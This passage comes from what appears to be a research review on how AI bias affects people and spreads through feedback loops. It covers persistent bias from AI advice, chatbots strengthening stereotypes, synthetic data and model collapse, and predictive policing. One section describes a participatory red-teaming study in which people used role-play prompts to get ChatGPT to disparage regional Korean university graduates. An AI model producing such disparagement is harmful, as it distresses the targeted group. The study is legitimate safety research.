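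The 2023 paper's conclusion that biased advice can influence people "in the long term" goes well beyond its data. The second phase was part of the same experiment, and the paper reports no delay before it. In the second experiment, the error rate roughly halved as soon as the AI was gone.

The 2026 results are weaker still. Among students who had no warning, errors fell clearly once the AI was off, and the three groups in the first experiment (the third had read that 80% of the advice was correct) no longer differed reliably from one another. They also did not differ on the samples with equal numbers of cells. This falls short of a failure to replicate, because the experiment had no group that worked alone throughout, and an error rate of 19% is still well above the roughly 5% of unassisted people in 2023. A later experiment in the series did include an unassisted group. In that experiment,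 a warning gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than those without it.

The studies make it likely that people keep some of a system's bias for at least a few minutes. The cycle depends on whether they keep it until the following week, which is unknown. A nurse who uses a biased tool every morning doesn't need to remember its bias for long, because she is exposed to it again the next day. The effect on someone who occasionally sees a stereotyped picture depends much more on how quickly it fades.

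### Beliefs that people already hold

Participants had no prior opinions about Lindsay Syndrome because the disease was invented. But people already have opinions about men and women, which may be harder for a chatbot to change, or it may only strengthen the opinions that already match its bias.

In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) found that telling people an AI had generated some of the statements they were reading made no difference to their agreement with the gender-biased ones. The researchers took 20 biased statements in Spanish from Google's autocomplete suggestions, such as one that men repress their feelings, and mixed them with 20 accurate statements written by people, such as one that women tend to hold fewer positions of power. They asked 122 Spanish speakers to rate their agreement with the statements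 on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating for the biased statements was 3 whether or not participants were told about the AI, compared with 4 for the accurate statements when participants had no information about the source.

This experiment can't show whether exposure to biased output changes people's beliefs, because Serrano and colleagues varied only what participants knew about the source and did not measure beliefs before and after reading the statements. Its result is somewhat at odds with those for sad faces, where the label "AI" made people give way about twice as often or more. The task may explain the difference. An AI could well be better than a person at averaging 12 faces in half a second, but few people would expect it to know more than they do about whether men hide their feelings. The label was also vague, since participants did not know which of the statements it applied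 to.

Agreement between people and models is weak evidence that the models influenced the people, because the models learned from people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that language models' errors in forecasting future events closely matched those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus, with a correlation of 0.87, but the forecasters had made their errors before ChatGPT existed. The study did not examine social groups, but its results show why finding that heavy users of a chatbot share its stereotypes would not establish that they got them from the chatbot. The paper also suggests that models could act as a "bias lock" by confirming people in errors they would otherwise have corrected, which would entrench existing biases without adding new ones. This is a reasonable guess, but the correlation does not test it.

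Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on beliefs more directly, in two experiments where a chatbot stated a sexist stereotype to participants. The experiments involved 2,065 people, and the analysis plans were published beforehand. Humanlike chatbots strengthened conservative women's belief in the stereotype, to the extent that the women credited the chatbot with a mind and trusted it. A longer account of the research, *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women’s Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, reports that a stereotype about gender and mathematics had no such effect on liberal women or conservative men. In a final experiment, the chatbot stated a different stereotype, which liberals are more inclined to believe, and indirectly influenced liberal women.

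If this pattern holds up, chatbots mostly strengthen stereotypes that people were already inclined to accept. An average over all users could then hide an effect on some of them. The people a stereotype disparages could also be among those who come to believe it more.

### Members of the disparaged group

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied how repeated disparagement affects its targets in South Korea, where people often look down on graduates of universities outside the Seoul area. The dismissive word for such a university is *jibangdae*. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of these universities as red-teamers, people who attack a system on purpose to find its faults. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, to disparage people like themselves.

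Participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. Many drew on things that had happened to them or that they feared would happen. A private tutor, for example, had the chatbot play a parent in a competitive neighbourhood who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then criticises him to a friend on the phone. Without being asked for these details, ChatGPT added that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence when he spoke.

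Questionnaires before and after the task showed large increases in distress and negative feelings. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities, and their collective self-esteem, meaning how they regard their group and their place in it, fell. They thought others saw the group less favourably, and they felt less worthy as members of it. Their private opinion of the group and their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly. To one participant, hearing from a chatbot felt like hearing from "the whole world", since it had learned from society at large. A chatbot's insults are harder to dismiss than a rude stranger's if the user thinks the chatbot reflects public opinion.

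Participants also said they were proud of their successes and felt they were protecting others from harm, and many valued the chance to talk about a form of discrimination that Koreans rarely discuss openly. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more time. Kim and colleagues report empowerment, but they base this on the interviews, and positive feelings on the questionnaire stayed level. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because their reactions were worrying.

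The study can't show how much of this distress came from the chatbots, because it had no control group and participants provoked the insults themselves, often by revisiting painful memories. One man felt ashamed of having tried to make ChatGPT call him inferior, even though all his attempts failed, so the task could hurt even when the output was harmless. A comparison group that wrote about the same memories without a chatbot would help separate the two causes. The fall in collective self-esteem was also only just significant (p = 0.049), which is weak evidence in a study that tested several scales on 20 people. But the researchers turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and such output may hurt people like them most.

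Unlike the study's participants, ordinary users don't ask for disparagement, probably see much less of it in one sitting, and have no sense of mission to soften its effect. The study doesn't show whether a regional graduate who asks for help with a job application and is advised to aim lower would be more or less distressed than the participants were.

Kim and colleagues chose their questionnaires partly because of research on stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse at a task when they fear confirming a bad stereotype about their group. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson introduced the idea in 1995, after finding that Black students at Stanford University did worse on a difficult verbal test if they believed it measured their ability. Later experiments reported similar effects for women in mathematics. If the theory is right, a chatbot that reminds a girl of the stereotype could lower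 her marks, which would then seem to confirm the stereotype.

Kim and colleagues call stereotype threat "well-documented", but its replication record is much weaker than that suggests. In 2015 Paulette Flore and Jelte Wicherts pooled the experiments on schoolgirls and found a small average effect, and signs that studies finding no effect had tended to go unpublished. In 2018 they and Joris Mulder reported a test of 2,064 Dutch pupils aged 13 and 14, using a plan that a journal had accepted in advance. Stereotype threat did not lower the girls' mathematics scores. Supporters of the theory expect the effect mainly on hard tests, or among girls who care about mathematics or feel anxious about it, but the researchers found no such differences. One study of Dutch teenagers doesn't refute the theory for every group and subject, but large tests with a plan fixed in advance deserve more weight than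 many small ones.

This weakens an argument that Shieh and colleagues made about generated stories and Chu and colleagues made about older people and memory, since both cited experiments of this kind. It does not affect the Korean results, which concern how people felt after 45 minutes of insults, because Kim and colleagues did not test whether anyone performed worse.

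## Does biased output return in the next model's training data?

Biased output can reach the next model even if no reader believes it, as long as it appears somewhere that a developer collects data. For example, a hotel might post a chatbot's descriptions of its rooms, and a year later a developer's crawler might copy the page along with millions of others. Labels can spread the same way. People let software tag the photographs they put online, and another system, later trained on those tags, learns from them what a nurse or a doctor looks like. Developers also have models write training examples on purpose, because real ones are scarce, costly or private. All of these are synthetic data, which means text, images or labels that a model produces and someone then uses to train another model or a later version of the same one.

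The problem of model output returning as training data is older than ChatGPT. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) mentions that it had come up in machine translation by 2011 and in speech recognition by 2022. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) gives the example of image searches for baby peacocks, where unrealistic AI images crowded out pictures of real chicks.

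### How much of the web do models write?

The best recent estimate comes from the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of the 49 snapshots that Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, took between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a program that scores it from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted every page that scored at least 0.2, including pages that a person wrote and AI substantially edited. In July 2026, 10% of pages met that threshold. Many pages in that snapshot were older than ChatGPT, though, and among pages with a publication date after its release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

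Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those pages may not be typical of the rest. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022 as AI-written, when hardly any could have been, but that error rate is too low to change the overall result. On a subset of pages, it agreed with a commercial detector from the same company 96% of the time. But most pages are human-written, so two detectors that flagged pages at random at the same rates would have agreed about 90% of the time.

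Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found the same figure in a different sample in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They took websites that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025 and tested the longest paragraph from each. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The match with Pew is partly a coincidence, because Pew's 35% covers everything since late 2022, including the early months when AI text was still rare. The share among pages published in 2026 is therefore probably higher. Both teams also used detectors from the same company, so their results could share the same errors.

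Neither study counted stereotypes, so a model-written page isn't necessarily biased. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and much more positive in tone. They found no significant narrowing of writing style. If these results hold, AI text may be adding less open disparagement and more erasure to the web than human text does.

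How much AI output enters the training data also depends on which sources a developer chooses. In early 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in about 9% of pages on .com addresses, 5% on .org addresses, and 1% on the sites of American universities and government bodies.

### When the loop makes labels more skewed

Suppose a collection of photographs shows women who work in hospitals. People have tagged 67% of them "nurse" and the rest "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. As with the photographs of cooks, a model that aims for accuracy will tag every new picture "nurse". If users post enough of these newly tagged pictures to double the collection, the share tagged "nurse" rises to 83%. A model that samples, tagging a random 67% of the new pictures "nurse", leaves the share at 67%. Taori and Hashimoto use this example to show that the same loop can be harmful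 or stable depending on how the model picks its answers.

Their main result is a limit on how far the bias can grow. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k more, and all of them join the data for the next model. The symbol δ (delta) stands for the faithfulness error, the most by which the skew in a model's output can differ from the skew in its training data. However many rounds go by, the average difference between the skew in the model's output and the skew in people's own labels is then at most

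(m + k)/m × δ

If people and the model label equal numbers of examples (m = k), the limit is 2δ. If the model labels nine examples for every one that people label (k = 9m), the limit is 10δ. If people label none, there is no limit.

Let B be the long-run difference between the model's skew and people's. After many rounds, the model's labels make up k/(m+k) of the data, so the data's skew differs from that of people's labels by B·k/(m+k). The next model adds at most δ to that difference, so B can be no larger than δ + B·k/(m+k), which rearranges to the formula above. This is the toy model from the start of the report, with s = δ and g = k/(m+k). When δ is 3 points, the limits are 6 points for m = k and 30 points for k = 9m, the same levels at which the toy model settled for g = 0.5 and g = 0.9.

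If models write 35% of new web text, the current figure, and have no influence on the rest, the multiplier is 1/0.65, or about 1.5. Feedback through the web could therefore increase the bias a model introduces in one round of training by about half. If models wrote 80%, the multiplier would be 5. These estimates are rough because the theorem concerns labels on a fixed kind of example, not whole web pages.

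The limit also depends on assumptions that the web doesn't meet very well. It assumes that old data stay in the collection, that the mix of photographs never changes, and that extra data never make the model less faithful. It also assumes that m and k are the same in every round, although the share of AI text has been rising since 2022, and that every label the model produces goes online, although real users throw away results they dislike.

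Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that people keep labelling exactly as they did before the model existed. The participants who kept misjudging tissue samples after their AI was gone had changed how they labelled. If people's labels drift towards the model's, the m new examples no longer pull the data back.

Taori and Hashimoto tested this feedback loop on three tasks. The first used small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs. When the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points after 90 rounds. When it labelled half of them, the share rose by 0.3 points. The model's accuracy improved in both cases because the training data had grown tenfold, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have seen no reason to stop.

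The second task used the collection with the cooks. In activities where women were the majority, they made up 70% of the people in the data, but the first model already labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, that share was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures and 95% when it labelled half. Activities where men were the majority became more male at the same time. About three-quarters of the rise from 70% to 97% came from the first training, before any output had returned to the data, though after that the loop could add at most 10 percentage points.

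For the third task, GPT-2 completed sentences from the web, 23% of which were toxic in the original. When the model chose words at random from the more likely options, 14.5% of its completions were toxic, and this did not change over the rounds. When it searched for the single most probable text, toxicity fell to 11.5%. The same method raised the number of stray quotation marks from 2.5 per text to 5.7, which is more than the formula allows, though the theorem doesn't strictly apply because this way of generating text isn't faithful to the data. A feedback loop can therefore push output further in whichever direction the model already leans, which in this case was toward less toxic text.

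Most chatbots sample their words, but this helps only if the probabilities are faithful. The near-uniform profiles of American workers suggest that the probabilities often aren't.

### Six generations of biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran the loop with whole texts instead of labels. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, on 27,752 short biographies written by people and spread evenly over 28 professions. They then had the model write biographies and trained it on its own output, for five rounds. In the "seeded" runs, the model continued from the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a real biography, so it wrote roughly half of each text. In the "few-shot" runs, it was given three real biographies and wrote a complete new one.

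The researchers tested each version on about 19,600 real biographies by having it choose between the person's profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. The gender gap in the table is the typical difference, in percentage points, between the model's accuracy for men and for women in the same profession. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing gets about 25%. In a control run, the model kept training on the human biographies.

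| Rounds after the first training | Control: gap | Control: MMLU | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 38.2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 36.3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 34.6 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | – | – | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

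In the seeded runs, the gap rose from 13.2 to 20.4 points by the fourth round, while in the control it never exceeded its starting level. Some professions changed far more than the average. The model was initially 8.8 points less accurate for male nurses than for female nurses, and after five rounds the difference was 42.8 points. For attorneys, men's advantage grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that unfairness sets in before a model's general quality collapses, so bias can build up unnoticed. The seeded runs support this only in part. After one round, the gap had grown by 2.7 points and the MMLU score had barely changed. But the gap grew most in the fourth round, after the MMLU score had already fallen by more than six points. They also cite perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which kept improving. But they measured it on the text the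 model was training on at the time. In later rounds, the model had written much of that text itself, which made it easy to predict.

MMLU is a poor sign of collapse in this experiment because it fell almost as far in the control run. After four rounds, the score was 34.6 in the control run, which used human biographies, and 33.8 in the run that used seeded ones. Most of the loss evidently came from repeatedly training a small model on nothing but biographies. This weakens the claim about which came first, but it strengthens the case that synthetic text widened the gap, because both versions of the model lost about the same amount of general knowledge and only the one trained on its own writing became more unequal.

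In the few-shot runs, the gap did not grow steadily. It peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then returned almost to its starting value, while MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. A badly damaged model can look fair because, if it gives the same answer for every attorney's biography, it treats male and female attorneys alike. The gap for attorneys did fall, from 43.8 points to 0.2.

Runs that restarted each round from the same model, instead of continuing with the last one, better support the paper's conclusion. MMLU fell only to 39.1 in the seeded version and 37.3 in the few-shot version, yet the gap reached 18.3 and 19.7, respectively. But nearly all of the increase in the seeded version came in the first round, when the gap rose to 17.5. It then fluctuated and ended at 17.9, which looks more like a one-time increase than a spiral.

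The tables include no margins of error, and some results vary widely between rounds. In the seeded runs, the gap for physicians went from 5.1 points to 43.7 and then to 11.8 in consecutive rounds. Two other tests of stereotyping disagreed: one bias score doubled, while the score on a standard test of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences fell from 57.8% to 55.6%. The finding that the gap widens is plausible and consistent with the photographs of cooks, but it needs to be replicated with other models and groups.

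### Why rare content goes first

The "collapse" in that paper's title refers to model collapse, an older concern. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a gradual process in which models trained on earlier models' output represent the original data less and less accurately. They first lose rare content, and later their output varies very little and bears little resemblance to what people wrote.

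Chance alone can cause the early stage. Suppose one biography in 1,000 is about a deaf architect, and a model whose probabilities are perfectly accurate writes 1,000 new biographies. There is a 37% chance that none of them is about a deaf architect. If that happens and the next model learns only from those biographies, neither it nor later models in the chain will have any examples from which to recover the idea. Shumailov and colleagues show that if this process continues long enough, only one kind of content survives, and each kind's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. A group that starts with 5% of the data therefore has a 95% chance of vanishing.

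In the nurse example, a model that samples tags in proportion to their frequency in its training data keeps nurses at 67% on average. But if each model learns only from its predecessor's tags, any single chain of models will drift until every picture has the same tag, which will be "doctor" a third of the time.

Real training sets are so large that random sampling alone would take a very long time to eliminate a group that makes up 0.1% of the data. Models can remove rare content much faster by favoring likely output. A model trained on the stories Shieh and colleagues collected, for example, would have hardly any Native American or Pacific Islander names in its training data.

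Minorities are at particular risk because text by and about them is often already scarce, as African American English was in C4. But not all rare content is about minorities, and its loss alone can't explain why models stereotype women, who are half the population. It might explain why models stop mentioning female surveyors before they stop mentioning female nurses. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia text and then on several generations of its own output, but they did not measure the effects on social groups.

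The experiment also suggests that keeping some original text can limit the decline. Performance clearly worsened when no original text remained after the first generation, but the decline was minor when each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original examples.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. Two teams disagreed about the same graph, in which a face-generating system's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many of the alarming results depend on deleting all earlier data after each round. Developers instead keep their human text and add to it, and under those conditions the most widely feared kinds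 of collapse are avoidable.

That is a good answer to the worry that future models will be useless, but it is less reassuring about bias. An error can level off and still end up twice its original size. A model's average performance can also hold steady while its performance on rare cases gets worse, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves regard the loss of rare content as a real threat that can harm marginalised groups most. Keeping old human text in the training data protects rare voices, but it also preserves the prejudices of the time it was written.

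### What happened to the smaller group

Wyllie and colleagues tested whether such chains erase a minority. In some experiments, each model learned from labels that the previous one had assigned. In others, each image generator learned from the previous generator's pictures, and a chain of classifiers learned to label those pictures. The researchers used photographs of faces and pictures of digits in two colours, where the colours stood in for social groups.

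The clearest case of erasure came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the groups were men and women. The smaller group's share of the generated faces fell to 0% in fewer than ten generations. In FairFace, a collection that balances race and gender, the pictures deteriorated badly but the groups stayed balanced. With the digits, one chain ended up producing something like an "8" in both colours about equally often, while in another the majority colour became dominant. Collapse can eliminate a minority, but, as Wyllie and colleagues say, it is hard to predict which content survives.

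When each model was trained on the previous model's labels, accuracy on the digits fell by 10 to 15 percentage points over 40 generations, and the models became less fair. Checking each model against those labels would not have revealed either problem. Accuracy measured this way was close to 100%, and one of the main measures of unfairness was close to zero, because the previous model's mistakes were counted as correct.

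Mixing in an equal amount of real data slowed the decline greatly. But real data can also deteriorate if people stop using a system that serves them badly, as some non-native speakers do with voice assistants. Wyllie and colleagues also tried choosing training examples so that each group had a more equal share. This often made the results fairer, but it did little to improve racial fairness in FairFace, because the first generator produced too few usable faces of anyone who wasn't White. Wyllie and colleagues describe their set-up as a worst case, since all of a model's synthetic data came from the model just before it.

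### From small experiments to large models

Current large models are trained very differently from the models in these experiments. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B are tiny by comparison, and the biographies came to about two million tokens, a minute fraction of a large model's training data. Developers of large models combine many sources, keep text from before 2022, remove pages they consider poor, and usually check the synthetic data they deliberately generate. Proskurina and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might behave differently and that filtering could substantially change their results. The exact figures, such as a rise of seven points in four rounds, are therefore very weak evidence about the next version of ChatGPT or Claude.

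The mechanisms are more likely to carry over than the numbers, because curation mostly targets faults other than bias. A quality filter will catch a page of repeated quotation marks, but it isn't designed to reject a fluent, believable biography of a nurse called Sarah, even if the previous 10,000 nurses were also women. To detect that imbalance, a developer has to count who appears across the whole collection.

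Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect mainly the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They think the later stages, which shape how the model answers users, will probably be unaffected because developers mostly use newly made data there. But if another model made those data, its biases can reach the new model more directly than through the web. Some of these biases may be unfamiliar. A model trained on the stories Chen and colleagues collected, which overrepresent women, could inherit that overcorrection along with the stereotypes about who does which job.

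It is also unclear what happens when a model learns from the output of many models, as it does when trained on web text, instead of only its own. Their biases might partly cancel out, though that seems unlikely for stereotypes they share, such as the link between women and youth. A developer could test this by training two copies of a large model, one on data that includes AI-written pages and one on data without them, and comparing how each describes the same groups. Even a single training run at that scale costs far more than most university researchers can afford.

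## How can automated decisions produce the records that seem to confirm them?

When a system makes decisions about people, it shapes its own later training data, as AI text on the web can. This leaves some records missing, and they are harder to look for than AI text because they concern events that never happened, such as repayments on loans that a bank refused.

When a system records outcomes only for the people it approves, some of its errors get corrected and others persist. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 80%. If its model estimates 90% for a group whose true rate is 70%, the bank lends to them, sees three in ten default, and lowers the estimate. If the model estimates 70% for a group whose true rate is 90%, the bank lends to none of them, so its records never contain the repayments that would expose the mistake. Even if a new model's errors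 favoured and harmed groups equally often, most of the errors left after a few years would be harmful. The bank's own checks would miss them, because they compare predictions with results only for people who got loans.

Human loan officers also don't learn whether the people they refuse would have repaid. But officers differ, and one will sometimes lend to someone a colleague would have refused, which creates a record of whether such people repay. A model with a fixed cut-off makes fewer exceptions, so automation may remove this accidental source of evidence.

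In a simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommendation system started with no useful information and could learn whether users liked an item only by showing it to them. Its errors soon disappeared for the group that was keener on the item. They lasted much longer for the other group, and disappeared only because a few of its members, by chance, looked keen enough for the system to show them the item.

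### Five kinds of feedback loop

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by what a decision changes. They reviewed 24 papers and found five kinds.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | Students from a group that a college rarely admits stop applying |
| Individual | The people themselves | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions |
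| Feature | What the records show about a person | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result the system is trying to predict | A lender expects a default and charges more interest, which makes a default more likely |
| Model | Which results enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to |

The loops affect the records in different ways. In a model loop, records are missing. In an outcome loop, the records are misleading because the borrower might have repaid at the ordinary rate. In an individual loop, the records may be accurate because the decision has changed the person they describe. Lending can involve all five loops at once.

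An outcome loop can also make a model look better than it is. If the lender retrains its model on the defaults that its high rates helped to cause, the new model may be identical to the old one. Researchers call such a model performatively stable. Its predictions come true, but the same borrowers might not have defaulted under another lender's terms.

### Predictive policing in Oakland

Police record a crime only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it, so their records depend partly on where officers go. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug offences in Oakland, California, because a public health survey provided an estimate of drug use independent of police records. They combined the survey with a simulated population matching the city's demographics, and estimated that people used drugs at fairly similar rates across Oakland. But police made about 200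 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely poor and non-white areas, as elsewhere.

Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions to American police forces. The algorithm is based on models of earthquakes, in which one earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Each small area has a baseline risk of crime, and every recorded crime raises the risk there for a while. Officers give extra attention to the areas with the highest total risk. Using Oakland's drug crime records for 2011, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, even though the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same.

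The algorithm only reproduced the skew in the records, so this result involves no feedback. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to the next day's data. The predicted gap between targeted areas and the rest was then wider than without the extra crimes. Because they chose the 20% themselves, the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, but doesn't test whether they do.

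Critics pointed out that the scenario was hypothetical. PredPol does not predict drug crime and, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, Oakland did not use the software. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that she and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare police records of it with an independent source. She argued that any system that learns from uncorrected police records has the same problem. Some objected that people don't always take drugs at home. She answered that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not selling.

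Her reply is convincing about the skew in the records but less so about the loop, whose strength must depend on the kind of crime. An officer who stops people on a street corner may well find drugs that nobody would have reported, but he is much less likely to discover an unreported burglary.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models the problem as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime in one of two districts. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the district where that crime was recorded and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball for that district. The district with more recorded crime is therefore more likely to be patrolled, and only crimes found on patrol are added to the records.

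For example, suppose the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B because the police used to patrol A more, and each round consists of 1,000 patrols divided in proportion to the balls. Crime is equally common in both districts, and a patrol in either finds a crime 10% of the time. In the first round, 600 patrols in A find 60 crimes and 400 in B find 40. Adding a ball for each crime brings the urn to 120 for A and 80 for B, which is still 60% for A. The same split repeats in every round, so the crime records seem to confirm the original skew.

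The table shows A's share of the balls, which is also its share of the next round's patrols, for this case and for one in which patrols find crime 20% of the time in A and 10% in B. The figures are averages that exclude random variation. The corrected columns divide each district's finds by its share of the patrols.

| After round | Equal rates | Equal rates, corrected | A's rate is double | A's rate is double, corrected |
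|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 53% | 69% | 65% |
| 2 | 60% | 52% | 74% | 66% |
| 3 | 60% | 51% | 77% | 66% |
| 4 | 60% | 51% | 80% | 66% |
| In the long run | 60% | 50% | 100% | 67% |

Luck makes the outcome worse when the two districts are identical. In any one city, a few early finds in one district attract more patrols there, and each district's share of patrols eventually settles at a level nobody could have predicted. If the urn starts with one ball for each district, every final split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of the districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

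Ensign and colleagues prove that when the rates differ, the district with more crime (A) eventually gets all the patrols, even if patrols find crime there 11% of the time and in the other district (B) 10% of the time. A fair division would give A about 52%. But the process can be very slow. Ignoring random variation, B's record grows as A's record raised to the power 10/11, so if they start level, A still gets only about 65% of the patrols when its record has grown a thousandfold. That is a serious distortion, but no police force keeps the same model running long enough to reach 100%. A larger difference in rates speeds up the process, as the table shows. So does a rule that always sends officers to the top-ranked district, which would give A every patrol from the first day if it started with 60 balls to B's 40.

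The correction works because it removes the effect of the patrols on the record. Suppose district A gets 600 patrols in a round and district B gets 400, and patrols in both find crime 10% of the time. Dividing each district's finds by its share of the patrols gives 100 for both (60 / 0.6 for A and 40 / 0.4 for B). The two districts count equally, so each new round reduces the skew left by earlier records. Ensign and colleagues achieve the same balance by leaving some finds out of the record. The more likely police were to patrol a district, the more likely a find there is to be left out.

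This correction works only if the police know how likely each patrol was and patrol everywhere at least occasionally. If a district gets 1% of patrols, each crime found there counts as 100, so the estimates vary widely. If it gets none, there are no records to correct. The method also can't undo bias in what officers do when they arrive. If they search teenagers in district A and ignore teenagers in district B who are doing the same things, the corrected records will still show more crime in A.

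Crimes that residents report enter the records without a patrol having to find them. Ensign and colleagues find that these reports weaken the runaway effect but don't eliminate it, as long as the crimes that patrols find also enter the data uncorrected.

### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler looked for bias in a real trial in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw determined whether an algorithm or a crime analyst chose the boxes each day, and officers did not know which. The maps were for burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

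Across whole divisions, Black, Latino and White people each made up about the same share of those arrested on both kinds of day (p = 0.70). The algorithm's maps did not significantly increase total arrests across the divisions, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled.

| Inside the boxes, all three divisions | Analysts' maps | Algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crimes | 1,699 | 3,672 |
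| Arrests | 169 | 326 |
| Arrests of Black people | 82 | 182 |
| Arrests of Latino people | 67 | 112 |
| Arrests of White people | 20 | 32 |

These totals are adjusted for one division, which had fewer days with the algorithm's maps. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the extra crime in the algorithm's boxes, and arrests per reported crime were indeed similar or lower there. Arrests of Black people rose by a larger factor than arrests of White people, but the difference in the racial mix was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). However, the analysts' boxes had only 169 arrests, which may have been too few to detect a moderate difference.

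The trial is fairly good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps with the algorithm's did not much change whom officers arrested across a division. It can't show whether the two kinds of map shared a bias, because there were no days without a map. Brantingham and colleagues say their analysis doesn't show whether the arrests were systematically biased to begin with. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest.

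The trial also could not have detected a loop like the one in the urn. Such a loop builds up over many rounds, but the trial alternated the two methods at random from day to day in the same streets. If patrols on an algorithm day added crimes to the records, the analyst could also see those crimes when drawing the next map, so the loop would have affected both kinds of day. To detect it, researchers would have to keep some districts on one method and some on the other for a year or more, then check whether their records diverge.

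The choice of crimes also made a loop less likely, since victims report most burglaries and car thefts themselves. If patrols deter thieves, they could even have the opposite effect, because fewer crimes would enter the records where officers go and the next map would send them somewhere else. Patrols that used the algorithm's maps were associated with an average fall in crime of 7.4%, compared with 3.5% for the analysts' maps, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Brantingham and colleagues limit their optimism to systems of this kind, and write that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or crimes that officers have discretion over.

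The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) notes that two of the three researchers, Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler, founded PredPol. This is a reason to want an independent trial, though the randomisation and published counts make the result easier to trust than a company's own claims.

The Markup (2021), working with Gizmodo, later examined more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had delivered to dozens of American law enforcement agencies. It found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods that the software targeted and those that it did not. These differences don't show a feedback loop, because neighbourhoods can also differ in how much crime their residents report.

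Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and patrol-planning software to police, took over parts of it. Predictive policing continues, however. In February 2025 Amnesty International reported that almost three-quarters of police forces in the United Kingdom had used some form of it, mostly to forecast where crime would happen and less often to score individuals. That August the British government announced plans for a crime-predicting map of England and Wales by 2030. The risk of a feedback loop depends largely on whether these systems are trained on what victims report or on what officers find.

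### How less care can justify less care

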